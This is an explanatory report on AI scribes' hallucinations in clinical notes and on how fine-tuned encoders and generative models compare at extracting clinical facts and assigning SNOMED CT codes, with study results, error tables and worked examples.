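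A doctor at the end of a clinic is less able to spot an invented detail than a reviewer who can replay the conversation. This may be one reason the UC Davis doctors, who relied on memory, reported fewer hallucinations than the reviewers of Suki's notes, although the products and definitions also differed.

In the survey that accompanied the study of Epic's tool, 45.9% of clinicians said they felt comfortable relying on its summaries with little verification. Because the tool had a flagged rate of nearly 12%, this could mean that many clinicians trust it too much, although Yesil Science presents the result as a sign of distrust because it is less than half.

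### What happened when hospitals used the tools

The study with the strongest design so far was done at the University of California, Los Angeles. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Doctors with a scribe used it in about a third of their visits, roughly 15,250 in all.

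Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. Surveys suggested less burnout with either product. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild. When asked how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, doctors gave an average answer close to "occasionally" for both products (2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale). The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns.

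One mild event in 15,250 visits is only partly reassuring, because a count of one is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700 visits. The trial's main purpose was to measure documentation time, and its safety results depend on what doctors noticed and reported. A wrong diagnosis in a signed note might do no harm until another doctor reads it a year later, after a two-month trial has ended. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* acknowledges that the trial was short and took place at one medical centre, and calls for longer studies that measure effects on care.

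In a Stanford pilot with similar strengths and weaknesses, software emailed draft hospital summaries to the doctors on one ward every night for ten weeks, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The 11 doctors who staffed the ward could use, edit or ignore the drafts. Stanford (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors, and reports that the doctors felt much less burnt out although they saved only a little time. The doctors themselves reported the safety results, which would therefore not include errors they missed.

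These studies provide no evidence that hallucinations in signed notes commonly injure patients, but they are weak evidence against it because they had few ways to find delayed harm.

### What patients have noticed

Patients sometimes find errors that their doctors have missed. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes several of its cases:

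- A patient learned that they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination", and the scribe had left out "null".
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medication.
- A note told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

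The first and last cases are hallucinations, one a reversed negation and the other an invented treatment. The second may have begun as a speech recognition error, and the third is an omission. The cases are important despite their small number because the errors got past whatever review the doctors gave the notes. They cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many notes the scribes wrote or how many patients read theirs. Patients can also recognise some errors much more easily than others. Someone who has never taken Prozac will notice it in a letter, but few people would know that a test result should have had the word "null" in front of it.

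### Regulation

Stanciuc counts 27 AI scribes in use in England's health service. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, has not classified them as medical devices, so they do not have to pass its checks on safety and effectiveness before doctors use them. NHS England does tell buyers to ask suppliers for their error rates, so Stanciuc's conclusion that England has no national oversight of the products is slightly too strong. However, a figure from the supplier is much weaker protection than an independent test.

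Regulation in the United States was also unclear when hospitals began to adopt these tools. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports on an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, published a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. The article argued that the existing safeguards of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not clearly cover language models that summarise patient records. Such a summary contains no explicit recommendation and so looks like paperwork, but a doctor may choose a treatment based on what it includes or leaves out.

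## How does a fine-tuned encoder extract facts, and which errors does its design rule out?

An encoder first labels words in the note. Further classifiers then predict what those words indicate about the patient and which code they match. Each step can produce errors, but not always the same kinds that a generative model makes.

### From words to spans

The invented note reads:

> Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. Metoprolol 25 mg stopped last week; start bisoprolol 2.5 mg.

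The program first splits the note into tokens and records where each one starts and ends. BERT's tokens come from a vocabulary of 30,000, according to Devlin and colleagues.

The encoder then computes one vector for each token, which in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers.

An encoder fine-tuned for named entity recognition uses each vector to choose among a few tags. If it only has to find drugs and problems, it needs five tags:

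- B-drug for the first word of a drug name, and I-drug for any later word of the same name
- B-problem and I-problem, which do the same for problems
- O for every other word

The letters stand for beginning, inside and outside. A classification layer on top of the encoder gives each tag a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k | i) = exp(wₖ·hᵢ + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·hᵢ + bⱼ)

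Here hᵢ is the vector for token i, wₖ is a list of 768 weights for tag k, and bₖ is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The sum runs over the five tags. The layer has 5 × 769 = 3,845 adjustable numbers, compared with 110 million in the encoder below it.

For "Metoprolol", the result might look like this (the scores are illustrative):

| Tag | Score | Probability |
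|---|---|---|
| B-drug | 6.0 | 0.928 |
| O | 3.0 | 0.046 |
| B-problem | 2.0 | 0.017 |
| I-drug | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| I-problem | 0.0 | 0.002 |

The program takes the most probable tag. When a word consists of several tokens, Devlin and colleagues use the vector of the first one for the whole word. Consecutive tags then form spans. If the encoder tags the whole note correctly, the output is:

| Span | Tags | Characters |
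|---|---|---|
| chest pain | B-problem, I-problem | 7–17 |
| MI | B-problem | 30–32 |
| Metoprolol | B-drug | 40–50 |
| bisoprolol | B-drug | 82–92 |

The count starts at 0, and the second number is the position just after the last character. The output consists of these positions, which the program uses to copy the words from the note.

The B tag separates adjacent entities, such as two drugs listed with no comma between them. Some systems omit it. De Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, tried both schemes, and nearly every encoder scored higher without B tags, perhaps because it had fewer tags to learn. They also replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each label, so one word can have several labels.

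### Learning the tags

During fine-tuning, the program compares the model's probabilities with the tags that people have given the same words, and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | i)

where yᵢ is the correct tag for token i and N is the number of tagged tokens. In the example above, "Metoprolol" adds −ln 0.928 = 0.07 to the sum. If the model had given the correct tag a probability of only 0.05, it would have added 3.0. Training adjusts the weights of both the classification layer and the encoder to reduce the average loss.

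A fine-tuned encoder trains on the same formula as a generative model, but the correct answer is a person's judgement about a word in a clinical note instead of the next token. The encoder therefore learns the task directly, though it also learns the annotators' mistakes and habits.

### Whose illness, and is the drug current?

So far the output lists chest pain, a heart attack and two beta-blockers, which is little better than a keyword search. A second classifier has to add the assertion status.

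Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Medication Information Extraction Using Transformer-based Deep Learning Architectures*, built one for a competition on medication changes. Their program puts a marker before and after the drug name and runs the sentence through an encoder. The vectors for the markers and for the whole sentence then go to a softmax layer, which chooses among the permitted answers. The competition's scheme first asks whether the note discusses a change to the drug. If so, it asks five more questions:

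| Question | Permitted answers | Metoprolol |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Start, stop, increase, decrease, unique dose, other change, unknown | Stop |
| When? | Past, present, future, unknown | Past |
| How certain is it? | Certain, hypothetical, conditional, unknown | Certain |
| Who changed it? | Physician, patient, unknown | Unknown |
| Is the change negated? | Yes, no | No |

The note does not record who stopped the metoprolol. The classifier can still answer correctly because "unknown" is one of its labels.

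For problems, the usual labels are the six i2b2 values, such as "present", "absent" and "associated with someone else". In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder to assign them. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software. In the i2b2 notes, they found that 95% of the relevant context lay within the nine words before a mention and the 15 words after it. "Denies" and "Father" are both well within that range, but a "Family history" heading at the top of a long list might not be.

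Some labels are also rare. Kocaman and colleagues count roughly 12,600 examples, and only 131 of them concern someone other than the patient, so a classifier has few from which to learn that a father's heart attack is not the patient's.

The tags can also include the drug's status. The Hungarian system described in *Granular by design* (Berzi, Berényi and colleagues, 2026) labels each drug as current, stopped or not taken, linked to an adverse event, or a known allergy. Its tagging method differs from the word-by-word softmax above, but its labels are also fixed.

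### Choosing a code

The last step is entity linking. SNOMED CT has too many codes for an ordinary classification layer to learn from examples. A public benchmark built on 272 annotated hospital summaries has about 219,000 eligible codes, and the summaries contain examples of only 3% of them.

Linking systems avoid this problem by searching the terminology itself. *SNOBERT* (Kulyabin, Sokolov and colleagues, 2024) uses one encoder to tag the spans and another to turn each span into a vector. It compares this vector with those of about 200,000 SNOMED CT entries, and a further model reranks the closest matches.

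*SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) adds a more careful selection step. An encoder retrieves the ten closest entries, then other models score these and an eleventh option, "none", and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each entry comes with its official name, two synonyms and its parent category, so the models can recognise codes that had no labelled examples in training. After training on SNOMED CT's synonyms and hierarchy, but before training on any annotated notes, one encoder ranked the right entry first for 71% of the mentions whose codes were missing from the training notes.

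In both systems the program copies the code from the terminology, so no model has to write it digit by digit. The code alone can still mislead, because the benchmark's rules give denied illnesses and relatives' illnesses the same codes as the patient's own. In the invented note, "MI" gets the ordinary code for a heart attack, and only the assertion status shows that it was the father's.

### What the design guarantees

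The encoder tags words in the note, so every span it extracts is in the note. If the note doesn't mention aspirin, no combination of tags can produce the word. A reviewer can also click on an entry to see the words it came from, which is much quicker than searching a record for the source of a generated sentence.

The guarantee does not cover where the span begins and ends. BERT's tokeniser splits "2.5" at the decimal point, so a system that marks doses could start the span too late and return "5 mg", twice the prescribed amount. Abdul-Quddoos, Dong and Qian (2025), in *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models*, scored six encoders on locating drugs in text. The average F1 was 0.92 when the start and end positions had to match exactly and 0.96 when an overlap was enough, so a few spans were in the right place but had the wrong boundaries.

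The model picks every label and code from a closed set, so it cannot make one up, but the set may not contain the right answer. In Songsiritat's system, the ten retrieved entries included the right one for 97% of mentions, but for only 77% of those whose code never appeared in the training notes. When the right entry was missing, the models could only pick a wrong code or "none". The code list also has to be up to date, because SNOMED CT retires codes. In the release that Songsiritat used, 100 of the codes in the training notes were already inactive.

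A label may also mean something other than its name suggests. Berzi and colleagues' "current" label includes drugs the patient took in the past and drugs a doctor has only recommended. A medication list made from every "current" drug would include many that the patient does not take, even if the model made no errors.

A fine-tuned encoder gives the same result for the same note because its weights are fixed and the program picks the most probable label instead of sampling at random. Epic's summarising tool, by contrast, often produced two versions of a summary with different meanings. Retraining changes the encoder's weights, and small rounding differences between computers could change the label when two are almost equally probable. Repeatability makes errors easier to reproduce and fix, but an error will recur in every note with the same wording until someone fixes it.

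Applied to the types of error in generated notes, these guarantees give a mixed result:

| Type of error | Can an encoder system still make it? |
|---|---|
| Invented drug, illness or test | No, although it can label an irrelevant word as one |
| Invented code | No |
| Unsupported cause | Only by wrongly connecting two things that are both in the note |
| Changed drug or dose | It cannot substitute another drug, but it can cut a number short or attach a dose to the wrong drug |
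| Reversed negation | Yes ("chest pain: present") |
| Wrong person or date | Yes ("MI: present") |
| Changed status | Yes ("metoprolol: current") |
| Omission | Yes (by tagging "bisoprolol" as O) |

### When "stopped" becomes "current"

If the second classifier labels metoprolol as current when the note doesn't support this, the drug stays on the patient's medication list, even though the span is genuine and the label is permitted. This is as dangerous as a generated summary stating "continues metoprolol" without support from the note.

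An encoder can find a drug mention but mislabel its status, and such errors are common enough to matter. Berzi and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.96 for current drugs but only 0.82 for stopped or untaken ones, of which it labelled 81% correctly. A simpler version that ignored status found 97% of all drug mentions, so the full system probably found most of the other 19% but labelled them wrongly. Current drugs made up 90% of the annotations, so the model had far more training examples of them.

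The University of Debrecen runs these models on 700,000 to 800,000 documents a year, for research rather than treatment. The 6,000 annotated documents contained 4,735 mentions of drugs that patients had stopped or not taken. If such mentions are equally common in the documents processed each year, the system would miss or mislabel more than 100,000 of them annually.

Errors also build up from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues' best model found drugs with an F1 of 0.98. For drugs with a change, it identified the type of change, such as "start" or "stop", 89% of the time. When finding the drugs, detecting changes and answering the five questions were done in sequence, overall accuracy fell to 62%.

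The model's 97.9% accuracy on whether a change was negated is less impressive than it looks, because only six of the 335 changes in the test notes were negated. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 98.2%. A closed label set does not prevent a model from giving the most common label almost every time.

### A test with SNOMED CT codes

The clearest evidence for closed sets comes from a study published in November 2026. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three generative models for the SNOMED CT codes of terms in hospital summaries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. The summaries were the 272 from the public benchmark, with 68 set aside for testing. Each model worked in four ways:

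- *End to end*: it found the terms, counted their character positions and wrote the codes.
- *By mention*: it quoted each term instead of counting characters, and wrote the code.
- *With given spans*: it received the correct positions and only had to write the codes.
- *With retrieval*: it quoted the terms, a search program found five candidate codes for each, and the model chose one.

Born and colleagues then checked whether each code existed in the American edition of SNOMED CT. They also tested three specialised systems that choose codes from a terminology. One was KIRI, a dictionary-based system that won a 2024 competition on these notes. The others were Amazon Comprehend Medical and a product from emtelligent, the researchers' employer.

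| System | Non-existent, share of all codes | Non-existent, share of distinct codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, end to end | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 2–16% |
| Generative, by mention | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 44–61% |
| Generative, given spans | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | Not reported |
| Generative, with retrieval | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 19–23% |
| KIRI | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 0% | 0% | 22% |
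| emtelligent's product | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The two percentages differ because the models tended to repeat real codes but make up new false ones. For example, a model might give the right code for high blood pressure 90 times and ten different false codes once each. Then 10% of all the codes it gave would be false, but 10 of the 11 distinct codes (91%) would be false.

Short laboratory abbreviations, such as MCV (the average size of a red blood cell), caused the most trouble. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of tests. One of its LOINC codes for MCV was correct in that catalogue, but another stood for the maximum size of a tumour.

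The prompts may have encouraged guessing. When the models worked by mention or with given spans, they were told to give a code for every term, with no option to decline. The end-to-end prompt allowed an all-zero code for uncertain cases, yet the rates with that prompt were about as high. The paper does not state whether an all-zero answer counted as a non-existent code.

The specialised systems invented no codes because they can only choose codes that exist, but they can still choose the wrong one. Amazon's system had an F1 of only 22%, even when it got credit for having the right code anywhere among its top five suggestions. When only the first suggestion counted, F1 was 0.25%, largely because the system often chose a code that was somewhat too broad or too narrow.

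### Wrong codes that exist

A hospital can catch non-existent codes without an encoder by looking them up in the current release of SNOMED CT. An even simpler test is to verify the last digit of the code, which is a check digit calculated from the others. It was wrong in nearly all the false codes in this study.

A lookup misses wrong codes that exist, and the results with given spans show how many there were:

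| Model | Right code | Existing but wrong code | Non-existent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

Existing but wrong codes were two to four times as common as non-existent ones. Systems that choose from a list can also choose an existing but wrong code.

Many of these wrong codes were probably close to the right one. Scoring required an exact match, so the general code for a creatinine test counted as wrong if the annotation specified creatinine in serum. Songsiritat gives a similar example, in which "kidney stone" gets no credit when the annotation names a particular type of kidney stone. Such errors seldom matter much to a patient, but coding a heart attack as a blood clot could matter a great deal.

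Retrieval removed almost all the non-existent codes, but seems to have cut F1 from 44–61% to 19–23%. The two ranges may not measure the same thing, because the higher scores probably count a term as correct if it was found, even with the wrong code. Working by mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 55%, but when it was given the exact positions of the terms, it chose the right code for only 45% of them. The higher recall would be odd if it counted only correctly coded terms.

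Born and colleagues also report an overlap score. For each code, they divide the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked, then average the results over all codes. This score does depend on the code, and retrieval raised it for all three models, from 5–9% to 12–15%. KIRI scored 50%. The search step was also basic, using a general-purpose model and only the official names of the entries, so an abbreviation such as MCV might easily fail to match. Born and colleagues say they did not try to optimise it.

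### What the study does and does not support

The accuracy comparison is weak evidence because emtelligent sells a competing product and used it to prepare the test. The researchers had the product annotate the notes again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 removed 13% of the new annotations as errors. They added the rest to the original human annotations, replacing the human ones where the two overlapped. The product's F1 of 90% therefore mostly measures agreement with its own annotations. Born and colleagues acknowledge this and say the figure is not a fair comparison.

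KIRI is a fairer comparison, but it was retrained on the newly annotated training notes, while the generative models were given only instructions. Some of KIRI's lead may come from having learned how the annotators mark terms.

The rates of non-existent codes are much more reliable, because they depend on the official list and not on anyone's annotations. However, the test left out medicinal products, so these rates do not cover codes for drugs such as metoprolol or bisoprolol.

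The study also does not show that encoders are better. Its best independent system was a dictionary, and it did not test an openly described encoder. Other results on the original annotations partly fill this gap. In 2024, Kulyabin and colleagues' encoders had an overlap score of 0.4194, just below the winning dictionary system's 0.4202. By October 2026, Songsiritat's system had reached 0.539, compared with 0.458 for a reference system based on the dictionary approach.

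Songsiritat's final version also includes a generative model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with a new output layer that scores the eleven options instead of writing text. This means that, like an encoder, it cannot invent a code.

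## Which kind of model extracts clinical facts more accurately?

Fine-tuned encoders usually extract facts more accurately than generative models that work from an instruction and perhaps a few examples. When researchers fine-tune the generative model as well, it usually scores slightly higher than the encoder, and its lead can be larger on notes from an unfamiliar hospital. The encoder is still much faster and cheaper to run.

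### Encoders against prompted models

Early tests favoured encoders. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2 with the best published results for fine-tuned encoders, using research literature rather than patient records. The encoder had an F1 of 0.909 at finding disease names, while GPT-4 reached 0.639 with five examples in its prompt. The gap was wider for relations between chemicals and proteins (0.734 against 0.376). GPT-4 scored higher on multiple-choice medical exam questions (77% against 42%), but these test knowledge and reasoning more than close reading. Both generative models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

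On patient records, some generative models have missed most of the facts. In *From BERT to generative AI* (Arzideh, Schäfer and Allende-Cid, 2025), medical students annotated 2,013 pathology reports and 413 radiology reports from a study of lung cancer patients. The best encoders had F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.88 on the pathology reports and up to 0.78 on the radiology reports. Several generative models that worked from instructions scored only 0.18 to 0.30. The facts they returned were usually correct, but they returned very few. For example, a model with a precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.30 finds only about 18% of the facts.

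Other generative models make the opposite error. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with a manual review of the charts of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, found 97% of the patients' conditions, but only 40% of the conditions it reported were right. Low recall therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt, and is not a general feature of generative models.

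Encoders have also beaten prompted open models by wide margins on smaller collections. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (2025) compared the two on German emergency department notes. An encoder fine-tuned on fewer than 130 notes found symptoms with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.45 for Mistral-Nemo, a generative model with 12 billion parameters. The test set had only about 22 notes, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large. *Evaluating Spanish Medical Entity Recognition* (Pan, Bernal-Beltrán and colleagues, 2026) used Symptemist, a set of 1,000 Spanish clinical reports in which experts had marked symptoms and findings. The best encoder scored 0.635, compared with 0.363 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and five examples in its prompt. Encoders also led on the paper's three other datasets, which cover personal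 details, occupations and places.

The strongest commercial generative models come closer to encoders in accuracy. De Almeida and colleagues compared nine encoders with several generative models on SemClinBr, a set of 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes with 12 types of entity. The best encoder, the multilingual mmBERT, scored 0.765. GPT-5, with an example note in its prompt and medium reasoning effort, scored 0.691, which was higher than five of the nine encoders.

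*Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 100 American discharge summaries. The task was to find sentences that call for action after the patient goes home, such as repeating a blood test, and sort them into seven categories. GPT-5.2 was given instructions and a few examples, while the encoders had been trained on other summaries from the same collection.

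| Task | Best encoder | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sentences that call for action | 0.866 | 0.813 |
| Sorting them, average of seven categories | 0.668 | 0.570 |
| Medication follow-up only | 0.668 | 0.405 |

The encoder was ahead of GPT-5.2 at finding the sentences on the like-for-like figures in the table by Dalmia and colleagues, who work for the AI company Centific. Their paper concludes that GPT-5.2 was ahead, by 0.895 to 0.668, but 0.895 is the average of GPT-5.2's scores for sentences with and without an action, whereas 0.668 is the encoder's average over the seven categories.

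### Fine-tuning both kinds of model

*Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026), a review of studies published from 2022 to 2025, states that encoders consistently outperform general-purpose generative models at recognising clinical entities. This is largely true when the generative models are only prompted, but not when they are trained on the same notes as the encoder.

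Fine-tuning a generative model used to be too expensive for most hospitals. Elvas and Carvalho estimate that adjusting every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 140 GB of memory. Most recent studies use LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them.

In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) used LoRA in one of the most informative comparisons. They fine-tuned LLaMA models and BERT encoders on the same 1,413 notes, most of them from UT Physicians, a medical practice group in Texas. The models had to find problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. LLaMA did this by copying each sentence and putting tags around the entities. In the scores below, an entity counts as correct only if the model marked its exact start and end.

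| Source of test notes | Training notes from that source | LLaMA-3-70B | BERT | LLaMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.011 |
| MTSamples (sample reports) | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.043 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.045 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.074 |

The choice of model made little difference to accuracy when there were plenty of training notes from the same source. LLaMA's lead grew as the number of those notes fell, and was largest on i2b2, whose notes neither model had trained on.

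The models also had to link each entity to details such as its dose, severity or negation. LLaMA-3-70B also led on this task, by about 4 points on the UT Physicians and i2b2 data, 5 on MIMIC-III and 12.5 on MTSamples. Because these links include doses, the 4-point lead at the main site may matter more than the 1-point lead in finding entities.

Generative models can also be more accurate when there are many more labels. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) used case reports of rare diseases, labelled with 113 types of entity. They trained two BERT encoders and nine open generative models on 1,672 sentences and tested them on 433 others.

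| Model | F1, partial wording accepted | F1, exact wording required |
|---|---|---|
| Two encoders | 0.836–0.841 | 0.764–0.803 |
| Eight generative models, 13 to 70 billion parameters | 0.882–0.914 | 0.840–0.880 |
| One generative model, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.833 | 0.780 |

The smallest generative model did no better than the encoders overall, but models with 27 billion parameters scored within a point of those with 70 billion. Medical pretraining gave no consistent advantage. A hospital may therefore not need the largest model or one with medical pretraining.

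*A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference. Across five clinical datasets, two generative models built on Llama 3.1 averaged 0.896 and 0.898 at finding entities, and the other models were 0.7 to 3.3 points behind. The generative models' lead was larger for relations, at 1.8 to 6.6 points. One of the encoders, a version of GatorTron, was unusually large, with 9 billion parameters, slightly more than either Llama model. Part of the generative models' lead in other studies may therefore come from their size rather than their design.

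The encoders' output format also affected their performance. Peng and colleagues' encoders did better when they received a question, such as a request to find the drugs, and marked where each answer began and ended than when they tagged every word. Most other studies used only tagging, so their results may understate how well encoders can perform.

### Two outliers

*Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (Baroian, 2025) reports the largest lead for a fine-tuned generative model over encoders. The data came from CADEC, a set of 1,250 posts about two drugs from an online patient forum. GPT-4o scored 0.871 after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while three encoders trained on 64% of the posts scored 0.605 to 0.645. With a short prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 0.831.

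These encoder scores are probably too low. Baroian trained all three for only five passes through the data and did not adjust the training settings for each one. The paper also cites a system from 2022 that scored 0.867 on side effects, by far the most common type of entity in these posts. Patients' forum posts contain much more everyday language than clinical notes, which may suit a general-purpose model. The result shows that 100 examples can be enough to fine-tune a strong generative model, but it is weak evidence of how much better that model is than encoders.

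Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best encoders outscored the best fine-tuned generative models. Their best fine-tuned Llama-type model scored 0.436 on Symptemist, 20 points below the best encoder. On a dataset with 22 types of personal information, the best fine-tuned generative model scored 0.0024, against 0.767 for the best encoder.

However, Pan and colleagues gave these models a classification layer that tagged each token, as in an encoder, so the models did not write any text. This set-up uses neither an encoder's two-way attention nor a generative model's ability to write an answer. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, may also have been too low. Pan and colleagues used 0.00002, while Hu and colleagues used 0.0002 with the same general method, as did Han and colleagues. The Spanish results are therefore good evidence that encoders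 extract entities more accurately than prompted models, but little evidence about how encoders compare with fine-tuned models that write out the entities.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the generative model was fine-tuned. Han and colleagues tested the same models with and without fine-tuning. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.273 with instructions alone and 0.914 after fine-tuning, and no prompted model scored above 0.337. The prompt listed the labels but gave no worked examples. Forcing the models to use only labels from the list changed most scores by about a point or less.

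Giving a general-purpose model a few examples can close much of the gap with fine-tuned models. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* tests models on assigning billing codes to radiology reports. GPT-5 scored 0.11 without examples and 0.58 with a few, still below the 0.70 of a group of five fine-tuned models.

A model needs examples partly because annotators follow rules that prompts seldom explain. In the discharge summaries that Dalmia and colleagues used, annotators had to label every sentence in the discharge instructions "patient instruction". Some sentences that told a patient to stop a drug had only this label, so a generative model lost points if it also labelled them as medication changes, even though a doctor would agree with it. An encoder trained on these summaries can learn the rule, so part of its large lead on medication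 follow-up may come from matching the annotators' labels rather than from more accurate extraction.

The number of entity types matters mainly for prompted models. In *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only had to determine whether each report mentioned cysts, nodules, calcifications or microcalcifications. It made two errors in 116 decisions, for an F1 of 0.98, but the test covered only 29 reports, and the researchers corrected errors in their reference answers during the evaluation. Arzideh and colleagues say that generative models are unsuitable when each document can contain many types of entity.

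A model can still be accurate with a long list of labels. *Decoding Complications* reports that GPT-5.4 sorted entries from stroke registries into 89 categories with an F1 of 0.889. Revising the prompt raised the F1 to 0.924, as recall rose from 83.3% to 92.9% and precision fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. Classifying a registry entry is easier than finding and labelling every entity in a long note, so the amount of text to mark up may matter as much as the number of labels.

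The amount of labelled data affects both kinds of model. In the German emergency study, a small set of notes was enough for an encoder to beat a modest prompted model. When both kinds are fine-tuned, the generative model seems to do better when data is scarce, as in Hu and colleagues' results. Peng and colleagues found that generative models already trained on several extraction tasks needed only 20% of a new dataset to score within half a point of what they scored when trained on all of it.

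A change of hospital can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Between UT Physicians and i2b2, BERT's score fell by 12 points and LLaMA-3-70B's by 6. Some of the i2b2 notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied the 25 MIMIC-III training notes. Both models had the advantage of this overlap, so it does not explain the gap between them. A prompted model does not learn one hospital's habits from labelled notes, so it might lose less accuracy when moved to another, but none of these studies compared prompted models with encoders at a new hospital.

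### Which facts each model gets right

A model can have a higher overall score without being better at extracting every kind of fact. Han and colleagues compared one of their best generative models, Med42-70B, with the clinical encoder UTH-BERT on each label.

| Kind of fact | Med42-70B | UTH-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The patient's condition | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Negation concerning the patient | 0.95 | 0.94 |
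| Improvement in the patient's condition | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Increase in a quantity, such as a test result | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Condition of someone other than the patient | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The generative model was much better at finding drugs, but the encoder was better at recognising that something had increased or improved. A hospital tracking whether patients are getting better might therefore prefer the encoder, despite its lower overall score.

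Neither model was reliable on facts about people other than the patient. Med42-70B found 92% of the patients' own conditions but only 41% of those labeled "other". The father's heart attack in the invented note would be hard for both models. The "other" label was much rarer than the patient label, so this weakness has little effect on overall F1.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Most studies use exact scoring, which counts an entity as wrong if its start or end is off by a single word. Hu and colleagues found that BERT missed more entities and returned more false ones than LLaMA, but made fewer boundary errors, so exact scoring helped BERT in that comparison. Exact scoring does not always favour encoders, however. In the Japanese study, it lowered UTH-BERT's score by 7 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by about 3.

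The Japanese study also did not require models to give the words' positions in the sentence, only the right words with the right label. This scoring suits generative models, which are poor at counting characters, as Born and colleagues' coding test suggests.

An encoder assigns each label a probability, and the program accepts the label if that probability reaches a chosen threshold. De Almeida and colleagues report the highest F1 that each encoder could reach on the test notes with any single threshold, while GPT-5 had no threshold to adjust. A hospital has to choose the threshold before it sees new notes, so it would probably get a lower score from an encoder than the paper reports.

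The split between training and test notes mattered even more. The main results come from a method that spreads rare entity types evenly across the two sets. With an ordinary random split, mmBERT's average fell from 0.765 to 0.690, almost exactly GPT-5's score. GPT-5's score comes from the even split, so this does not prove that the two models are equal, but it makes the encoder's 7-point lead much less certain. The prompt also told GPT-5 not to return overlapping entities, while the encoders could give one word several labels.

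The Brazilian encoders learned from about 600 annotated notes, while GPT-5 had only the example in its prompt. The comparison is realistic for a hospital that already has hundreds of annotated notes and is deciding how to use them. It cannot show which design is better at reading notes, because only the encoders had the chance to learn the annotators' rules.

A generative model has to write out every entity, so a limit on output length can cut off its answer before it finishes. Han and colleagues tested their fine-tuned generative models with two limits. At the higher limit, 4,096 tokens for most models, all eight larger models beat both encoders. At 900 tokens, the same eight scored 0.817 to 0.830, below both encoders.

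The lower output limit affected about a fifth of the sentences, but these contained about half of the entities. The larger models found 57% to 59% of the entities in sentences where their answers were cut off, and 91% to 94% in the others. The affected sentences were also more crowded with entities and probably harder, but the limit clearly had a large effect. Notes with many drugs and problems are the most likely to reach it. An encoder has a limit on its input, but its answers are not cut off in this way.

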